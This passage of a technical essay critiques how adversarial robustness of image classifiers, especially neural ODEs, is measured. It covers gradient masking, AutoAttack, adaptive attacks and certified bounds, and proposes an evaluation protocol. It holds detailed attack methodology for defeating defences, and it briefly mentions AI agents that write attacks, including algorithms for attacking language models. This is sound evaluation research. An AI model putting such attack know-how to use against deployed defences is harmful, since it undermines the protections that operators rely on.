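| BIM | 8/255 | 61.35 | 71.65 | 75.01 |
| Jitter | 8/255 | 18.30 | 31.81 | 44.87 |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 30.99 | 48.18 | 53.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 51.97 | 55.86 | 59.37 |

At 8/255, both PGD and BIM do less harm than a single FGSM step on all three networks. (Another table in the paper appears to swap the PGD and BIM columns, but that doesn't affect this comparison.) Ten steps with the same perturbation limit should do at least as much harm as one, and Athalye and colleagues list the opposite result as a warning sign that an iterative attack is failing. On Zubov-Net, BIM missed errors on at least 30% of the test images, since Jitter found errors on that many more than BIM did.

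The problem also appears in the ResNet-18 column, so it isn't specific to Zubov-Net. This ResNet-18 has no defence, yet PGD left it with 52% accuracy, and doubling ε lowered that by only half a point. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) attacked an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with 25-step PGD at 8/255 and reduced its accuracy to 0%. FGSM left that network with 43.0%, close to the 39.66% in the table, so the two studies differ mainly on PGD.

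In the Zubov-Net comparison, PGD and BIM were far from the worst case even on ResNet-18, an ordinary network, so we can't use their results to rank the other models. Step length doesn't explain the weakness, since ten steps of ε/8 are enough to reach the perturbation limit of ε from the original image. An adaptive solver doesn't explain it either, because ResNet-18 has no solver. Zubov-Net normally uses the adaptive solver Dopri5, but replacing it with fixed-step Euler lowered accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 only from 56.83% to 52.97%.

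The paper also reports three stronger tests at ε = 16/255. VNI computes its images on other networks and then tries them on the network under test. Square searches at random, without gradients, and the third test is AutoAttack. The accuracies are percentages:

| Network | No attack | VNI | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubov-Net | 91.29 | 23.11 | 24.91 | 6.84 |
| TRADES | 87.90 | 56.04 | 45.33 | 25.13 |
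| Zubov-Net trained with TRADES | 88.81 | 58.43 | 47.24 | 25.81 |

Zubov-Net's accuracy falls from 53.77% under FGSM to 6.84% under AutoAttack, so FGSM missed errors on at least 46.9% of the test images. VNI and Square don't use Zubov-Net's gradient, but each left less than half the accuracy that FGSM left. Athalye and colleagues list this as another warning sign, when attacks without the model's gradient succeed more often than one that uses it.

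The paper gives no FGSM accuracy for its TRADES network, so it doesn't show directly that FGSM would have reversed the order. Gomes's results suggest that it would. Of the nine published defences that showed no signs of gradient masking in Gomes's tests, the best kept 51.5% accuracy under FGSM at 16/255. Zubov-Net's 53.77% would have placed it above all nine, although Gomes used different test images.

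The stabilised neural ODEs rank in the same order under FGSM and AutoAttack, with Zubov-Net first, followed by the earlier designs LyaNet and Proj-NODE. But Zubov-Net's lead over Proj-NODE shrinks from 15.7 points under FGSM to 3.5 under AutoAttack. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES adds only 0.7 points to the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES alone. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and different training seeds would add to it, so this gain is weak evidence that the architecture helps.

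### How often published defences have failed

Neural ODEs are a small part of a much larger record. Athalye and colleagues did not pick easy targets. Their nine ICLR 2018 defences were all those at the conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access without offering a proof, so the failure rate is informative. Of the seven with masked gradients, their attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The table gives four examples, with the accuracy that each defence kept under the attacks its designers had tried:

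| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Filtering or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Stochastic activation pruning is a defense that switches off units at random. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step, which is what FGSM uses. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws and took many steps, which reduced the defended model's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

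Thermometer encoding is a clear example of a reversed ranking. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so its designers wrote a special version of PGD for it and also used that attack for adversarial training. The resulting network kept 80% accuracy under their attack at ε = 0.031, far more than adversarial training alone would have.

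Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding as usual but computed gradients as if it were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 30%, while an ordinary network with adversarial training kept 47% under their attacks. The encoding had made adversarial training worse, because the network had only learned to resist a weak attack. Results in the original paper already suggested that the attack was weak, since images computed on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, with full access to the defended network, lowered it only to 80%.

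After such failures, most researchers began designing attacks specifically for their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost no papers did this in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them using only existing techniques. Most were no more accurate under attack than an undefended network.

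One of these defences keeps only the k largest outputs in each network layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the class scores jump, which destroys the gradient by design. Other defences failed because the original attack maximised a loss that did not reliably indicate whether the classifier made an error, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could miss one.

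No single attack strategy would have defeated all 13 defences. This is direct evidence against the assumption of equal gaps, because an attack that works well on one defence can fail on another. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had. They chose the 13 to cover a range of ideas, so we can't treat 13 out of 13 as the failure rate for all defences. But they chose them before knowing the results and published every result.

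Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at recent top conferences. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was often more than 10 points, which is larger than the difference in most disputes between architectures.

These surveys cover papers that propose defences, whose authors have an interest in high scores. A neutral comparison of standard architectures might have smaller errors. However, an ordinary choice of solver was enough to produce a large gap for Huang and colleagues' plain neural ODE, which was not designed as a defence.

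### Claims that are only relative

Even a paper that claims only that one network is more robust than another depends on how much FGSM overstates each network's robust accuracy. The ranking would hold if the overstatement were about the same for every network, but an attack can overstate some networks' accuracy far more than others'. Between 20-step PGD and the strongest attack, SONet's accuracy fell by at least 50 points, while that of TRADES fell by about 5.

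A narrower claim, such as "Network 1 keeps more accuracy than network 2 under FGSM at ε = 0.3", avoids the problem because it describes the experiment without assuming anything about other attacks. But it has little practical value, since an attacker who can compute one gradient can usually compute more and run a stronger attack. Papers also rarely limit themselves to such a claim. Yan and colleagues called the robustness of neural ODEs intrinsic, which a statement about one attack can't support.

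### The cost of stronger attacks

Strong attacks take more computation than FGSM, but less than training. A 100-step PGD attack on all 10,000 CIFAR10 test images needs a million gradients, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. One epoch of training on 50,000 images needs 50,000 gradients, so the attack takes about as much computation as 20 epochs. The Zubov-Net study trained its networks for 140 epochs, and Huang and colleagues trained theirs for 350. A slow solver makes each gradient take longer to compute, but it slows training in the same proportion.

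Croce and Hein say AutoAttack needs only modest computation, and the Zubov-Net study ran it on neural ODEs. Researchers' time is the bigger constraint, since attacks designed for a particular defence can't be automated, according to Tramèr and colleagues. Gomes gives the time needed to design such attacks as a reason to look for less demanding tests.

Researchers have also overestimated how hard a stronger attack would be. The designers of the random resizing and padding defense dismissed an attack that used more of the possible random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues defeated the defense by averaging the gradient over random choices. PixelDefend cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, and its designers thought that attacking the whole system would require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a simple approximation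 to the gradient.

Assuming that the attacker has little computing power doesn't justify ranking models by FGSM either. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence isn't more robust than another just because it takes ten seconds to attack instead of one. Researchers with limited computing power have good reason to publish FGSM results without a ranking, but that limit doesn't make a ranking more reliable.

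### The correlation between FGSM and AutoAttack

The best defence of FGSM is that it often agrees with stronger attacks. Gomes tested 25 CIFAR10 networks at ε = 8/255 and found that accuracy under FGSM correlates with accuracy under AutoAttack among networks that don't mask their gradients. The paper shows this in a plot, and its table of accuracies makes it possible to calculate the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship:

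| Networks | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defended, without signs of masking | 16 | 0.996 |
| The same, plus undefended networks | 19 | 0.92 |
| All networks | 25 | 0.52 |

The correlation of 0.996 is high, and for such networks FGSM can clearly separate weak defences from strong ones. It is less reliable for close comparisons, because it overstated the AutoAttack accuracy of these 16 networks by 6 to 12.5 points, so a lead of up to 6.5 points under FGSM could reverse. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, so Gomes probably used about 200 images, and some of the variation in that gap is sampling error.

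But the argument is partly circular. Gomes identifies gradient masking partly by a large drop in accuracy from FGSM to stronger attacks. This tends to exclude networks on which FGSM is badly wrong before anyone measures how well FGSM does on the rest. A researcher with a new architecture doesn't know whether it masks gradients, and running a stronger attack to find out makes the FGSM ranking unnecessary.

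The six networks that Gomes identified as masking their gradients show how much this matters:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on FGSM images, ε = 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |
| Trained on FGSM images, ε = 8/255, after a collapse | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| Trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, ε = 16/255 | 57.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
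| Trained with limits on the size of weight updates | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

The four highest FGSM accuracies among all 25 networks belong to this group. Two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, rank first and second of eleven under FGSM but tie for ninth under AutoAttack. Adding PGD to the comparison would not have corrected their ranking, because they also take the top two places under PGD.

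Gomes suggests a check that takes less computation: measuring the cosine of the angle between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find for the same image. The average cosine is 0.72 for a network trained on PGD images at 8/255 and 0.07 for the network trained on FGSM images at 16/255. A low cosine is a useful sign that FGSM is a poor measure of robustness, but a higher one is less reassuring, since Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter still reach 0.45 and 0.48. Gomes also notes that each architecture needs its own reference value from a network already known to be robust, which a new architecture doesn't have.

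The correlation is least useful for networks trained only on clean images, which most of Yan and colleagues' comparisons use. Gomes tested three such networks, which kept 3.0%, 28.0% and 43.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under AutoAttack. The one with 43.0%, an undefended ResNet-18, scored higher under FGSM than eight defended networks that kept more accuracy under AutoAttack. One of the eight, trained on PGD images at 8/255, kept 35.0% under FGSM and 27.5% under AutoAttack.

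The CIFAR10 networks that Yan and colleagues trained on clean images scored between 24.3% and 33.6% under FGSM at 8/255. Those scores lie inside the range that Gomes found among networks with no robust accuracy. ODENet's 7-point lead over the CNN could therefore arise because FGSM works less well on ODENet, even if the two networks have the same robust accuracy.

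## What a comparison must include to support a ranking

When one network leads another under attack, only errors that the attack missed on the leader can overturn the ranking. Write g = A − R again for the gap between attacked and robust accuracy. Since g₂ cannot be negative,

$$R_1 - R_2 \ge (A_1 - A_2) - g_1.$$

If the attack works badly on network 2, that network looks more robust than it is, and network 1's true lead is larger than the measured one. A researcher who thinks a new design is more robust should therefore put most of the effort into attacking that design. Carlini and colleagues likewise ask designers to try as hard as possible to defeat their own defence.

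### Checks on the attack

Some relations between accuracies must hold for every classifier if the attacks work well, so a violation means that an attack is failing. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend checks of this kind:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as ε grows and reaches the level of guessing at large ε | A larger box contains every image in the smaller one |
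| PGD leaves no more accuracy than FGSM | PGD tries many points, FGSM only one |
| An attack that uses the gradient leaves no more accuracy than one that doesn't | An attacker who knows the gradient is free to ignore it |
| Random sampling finds no errors on images that survived the gradient attack | A directed search should beat a blind one |
| The attack reduces an undefended network to almost 0% | Ordinary training gives almost no robust accuracy at the usual budgets |
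| Doubling the steps or adding random starts hardly lowers accuracy | Otherwise the search stopped too early |

A plot of accuracy against ε satisfies the first check and takes less computation than it seems to. Carlini and colleagues suggest using binary search to find the smallest successful ε for each image. Halving the range from 0 to 0.5 eight times locates that value to within 0.002, and sorting the values across images gives the whole curve.

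The easiest check is to run the attack on an undefended network. On RobustBench, AutoAttack reduces an ordinary CIFAR10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.0%. In the Zubov-Net study, an undefended ResNet-18 kept 52% accuracy under PGD, so this check would have shown that the attack was weak before anyone compared the other networks.

For CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect PGD with steps of 1/255 to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries per image. They also recommend at least ten random starts. The number of steps times the step length should be at least 2ε, so that PGD can reach any allowed perturbation from any starting point. But PGD can level off without finding the worst case. Croce and Hein found that PGD with momentum tended to level off below the highest loss they could reach, whatever its step length.

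### Passing the checks is not enough

Feature Scatter passes most of these checks, even though its accuracy in Gomes's tests at ε = 8/255 was 67.5% under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. PGD lowered its accuracy more than FGSM did, and accuracy under PGD fell to 61.5% at 16/255 and to zero with no limit on ε. Under the gradient-free attack SPSA, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.0%, half a point lower than under PGD and probably a difference of one image. The clearest hint of the defence's weakness was that doubling ε lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, compared with more than 20 for most of the other published defences.

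Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a defence that showed none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. It adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be. Popovic and colleagues attacked it on 100 ImageNet classes, first with ordinary ten-step PGD and then with PGD that averages the gradient over 25 noise draws. These are the accuracies at ε = 4/255 for one version:

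| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | No attack | PGD | PGD, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | 50.94% (nothing to average) |
| With noise in the weights | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |

The noisy network seems 9 points more robust than the plain one, but it is 8 points less robust when the attack averages over the noise. The same reversal occurred in all ten ResNet50 comparisons, which covered five versions at two budgets.

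Researchers also look at how the loss changes during an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the MNIST format. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first error distinguished these networks better. A smooth loss curve is some evidence that PGD is running properly, but it is a poor measure of robustness.

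Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. A failed check is a good reason to reject a result, but passing every check only rules out the common mistakes.

### Counting the worst result for each image

Because one error anywhere in the box is enough, researchers who run several attacks should combine the results image by image. Here two attacks each leave 60% accuracy on five images:

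| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The average accuracy over the attacks is 60%, and so is the lowest accuracy under any single attack, but robust accuracy is at most 20%. Suppose that on a second network both attacks fool images 1 and 2 and no others. The two networks then have the same accuracy under each attack, but the combined result is 20% for the first network and 60% for the second.

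Carlini and colleagues report that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. But combining results requires no extra attacks, and it also ranks the networks when network 1 does better under one attack and network 2 does better under another.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack automates much of this. Two of the four attacks that Croce and Hein combined in it are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step length automatically. Auto-PGD starts with a step length of 2ε and checks the loss at fixed points, the first after 22% of the iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step length and restarts from the best point so far.

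One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the class scores z before the network turns them into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but it has no effect on DLR because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR10.

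The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again for nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random trials and needs only the network's scores. An image that is still classified correctly after all four attacks has gone through 19 gradient runs of 100 steps each, plus the random search.

No single attack is best on every network, as these accuracies from Croce and Hein illustrate. The first three networks are CIFAR10 defences, with ε of about 8/255, and the last is Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, with ε = 0.3.

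| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| PGD training (MNIST) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the level-set network, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero for almost every pixel, so an attack that follows it hardly lowers accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant alone makes ordinary PGD much stronger there. FAB fails completely on the k-winners network, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, but random search works well on it.

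AutoAttack also changed the order of published defences. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR10 models at 8/255. The two with the highest accuracies in their original papers, 68.7% and 66.9%, came 17th and 22nd, below Mądry and colleagues' much older network, which came tenth.

### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack's fixed design is also its weakness, because a new network can defeat all four attacks in a way that Croce and Hein did not foresee. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out which part of a particular network could make existing attacks fail and changes the attack to account for it.

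RobustBench lists the best known result for each model next to its AutoAttack result. Three entries, each an already robust CIFAR10 network with one component added, are a good test of AutoAttack. The added component is either a neural ODE block designed to have stable resting points or MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features.

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
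|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Under AutoAttack, each component seems to improve its network by 1 to 5 points. With better attacks, all three modified networks score slightly below the originals. For the neural ODE, testers computed adversarial images on the original network and tried them on the modified one. For MeanSparse, they replaced the component with a smoother approximation when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did against thermometer encoding. These results remove the evidence that the components help, but the table doesn't prove that the components do harm, because the original networks may not have faced equally careful attacks.

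Networks that use randomness need a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB, which stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw may undo the misclassification. In all nine of their tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy than had been published, by more than 10 points in seven of them. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random numbers in such networks and confirming that the attack then succeeds.

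RobustBench argues that standard attacks measure robustness accurately enough for most models if the benchmark restricts which kinds of model may enter, and it treats adaptive attacks as complementary. This is reasonable for adversarially trained networks of familiar types but less reassuring for a new architecture, because nobody knows yet what the standard attacks will miss.

### Other kinds of perturbation

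AutoAttack also tests one norm at a time, and a ranking in one norm may not hold in another. The usual CIFAR10 budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and each allows perturbations that the other excludes. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attack can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Under the ℓ∞ budget, a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

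A paper that claims general robustness needs several kinds of test. Carlini and colleagues suggest common corruptions, Gaussian noise of increasing σ, and small rotations and shifts, which a tester can try exhaustively without gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading CIFAR10 models under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case accuracy. A paper that limits its conclusion to ℓ∞ robustness can skip these tests.

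### Certified accuracy closes the gap from below

The leader's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, so it proves the ranking if it is higher than the other network's accuracy under attack.

For example, one small CIFAR10 network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is known to within 40 test images. The next model on the list has an accuracy of 29.35% under attack, which is below the small network's provable accuracy. The small network is therefore more robust on this test set, even though it classifies 44.73% of clean images correctly and the other model classifies 92.80%.

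Comparing two networks' certified accuracies does not show which network is more robust, because the method may give a much looser bound for one than for the other. The certificate must also be a proof. CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, by sampling gradients at random points. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) added a step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before it reaches the network. The rounding barely changes what the network does, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point, so CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score. Software that does produce proofs can also have bugs, and Talluri cites a study that found them in three established verification programs.

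### The best results so far

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network led RobustBench for CIFAR10 at 8/255. It has 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack, and its training used 300 million extra synthetic images.

More recently, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 76.63% at the same ε, for a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial images. The oscillators start in random states, so the team used the randomised version of AutoAttack, and they say the result isn't directly comparable with RobustBench's standard entries. They also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack and attacks computed on another network. These tests are sensible, but so many randomised defences have failed that an independent adaptive attack should come before any claim that this network is more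 robust than the leader.

RobustBench has no MNIST ranking. The best accuracy Croce and Hein found under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3 in 2020 was 93.96%, from the certified network. Later networks may have done better.

A comparison should also report clean accuracy next to every such figure, because making a model more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR10 models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found the robust ones 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

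### Automated testing and AI agents

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose which attacks to combine, a choice Croce and Hein had made by hand.

Talluri's software runs a quick screening before the slower attacks. One part flags networks with gradient masking, and 92% of the networks it flagged did have it. That figure doesn't measure how many masked networks it missed, which matters more for a ranking. Another part scores robustness from a network's internal features, about 30 times faster than running PGD. Its rankings have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, where 1 means identical order. At 0.81, about one pair of networks in ten is in the wrong order, so the score is useful for choosing which networks to test but not for deciding which of two is more robust.

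AI agents can also write attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can produce images that defeat a defence, given its paper and code. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the 24 simplified implementations from a course, but only 13% of the 51 from real research projects. In a later version of the paper, Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the real ones, and several agents together defeated 37%. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so agents can probably defeat far more now. In *Claudini* (2026), the algorithms that agents invented for attacking language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes such a search as the minimum test for any defence.

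Agents suit this task because anyone can verify a success by checking that each pixel stayed within the budget and running the network on the image. An agent's failure, like any failed attack, is weaker evidence. Agents and people both need working code. AutoAdvExBench found 211 suitable papers with published code but could reproduce only 46, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. For others to test a comparison, its trained networks and code must be public.

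### A redesigned protocol for MNIST and CIFAR10

To repeat Yan and colleagues' comparison in a way that could support a ranking, a researcher should match the two designs in parameters and computation, as in the appendix experiment with 20 block repeats and 20 Euler steps. The researcher should train both designs on clean images and, in a separate experiment, on PGD images.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
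|---|---|---|
| ε for the accuracy curve | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
| Larger ε, only to check the attack | 0.4, 0.5 | 16/255, 64/255, 128/255 |
| Main ε after PGD training | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| σ for the separate noise test | 25/255, 50/255, 75/255, 100/255 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |

All sizes refer to pixels in [0,1], and the noisy images are clipped to that range. Networks trained only on clean images will probably all have near-zero accuracy at the main ε, so the researcher chooses a smaller ε for them in advance and uses it for both designs. At this smaller ε, AutoAttack leaves the CNN with about half its accuracy on validation images.

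The researcher then tests every network with PGD (100 steps of ε/4 and ten random starts), AutoAttack, and adversarial images computed on all the other networks. FGSM serves only as a check on PGD. ODENet also needs its own attack, which could, for example, compute gradients through a copy with only five Euler steps and test the resulting images on the full network. For a neural ODE with an adaptive solver, a fixed-step copy can supply the gradients. The researcher combines all results image by image and also counts images that the network misclassified before the attack as errors.

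After that, testers try new types of attack on the leading design until one lowers its accuracy by much less than its lead. This rule can't guarantee that no stronger attack exists, but it would have exposed SOBlock, whose lead survived 1,000 steps of PGD and disappeared when Huang and colleagues changed the loss.

The main attack should use all 10,000 test images. If two networks disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.0 with 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 is enough for the checks. It must be random because the first half of the MNIST test set is easier than the second.

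Training seeds usually add more uncertainty than test images. With n networks of each design and a standard deviation of s points across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends t·s·√(2/n) points either way, where t comes from Student's distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom:

| Seeds per design | s = 2 points | s = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 4.5 | ± 11.3 |
| 5 | ± 2.9 | ± 7.3 |
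| 10 | ± 1.9 | ± 4.7 |

Ten seeds per model are a sensible target for networks this small. If ODENet averages 52% and the CNN 48%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the 95% interval for ODENet's lead runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points. This interval reflects only the variation between training runs. Resampling the test images along with the networks would also include the uncertainty from the choice of images, but no statistical method accounts for errors that every attack missed.

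A conclusion about neural ODEs as a class would need several such pairs, with different sizes and solvers. For this one pair, with ODENet ahead, each outcome would justify a different sentence:

| Outcome | Justified sentence |
|---|---|
| A check fails on ODENet | "The attack does not work properly on ODENet, so its lead is not evidence of robustness." |
| Both designs fall below 1% | "Neither design has meaningful robust accuracy at this ε." |
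| The interval for the lead includes zero | "We found no clear difference under these attacks," followed by the interval. |
| The interval excludes zero, all checks pass and further attacks barely change the lead | "ODENet kept 4 points more accuracy (95% interval 2.1 to 5.9) under the strongest attacks we tried, and is probably more robust at this ε." |
| The accuracy curves cross | "ODENet kept more accuracy at small ε and the CNN at large ε." |
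| ODENet's certified accuracy exceeds the CNN's attacked accuracy | "These ODENets are more robust than these CNNs on this test set at this ε." |
| ODENet leads only under noise | "ODENet is more accurate on images with Gaussian noise of this σ." |
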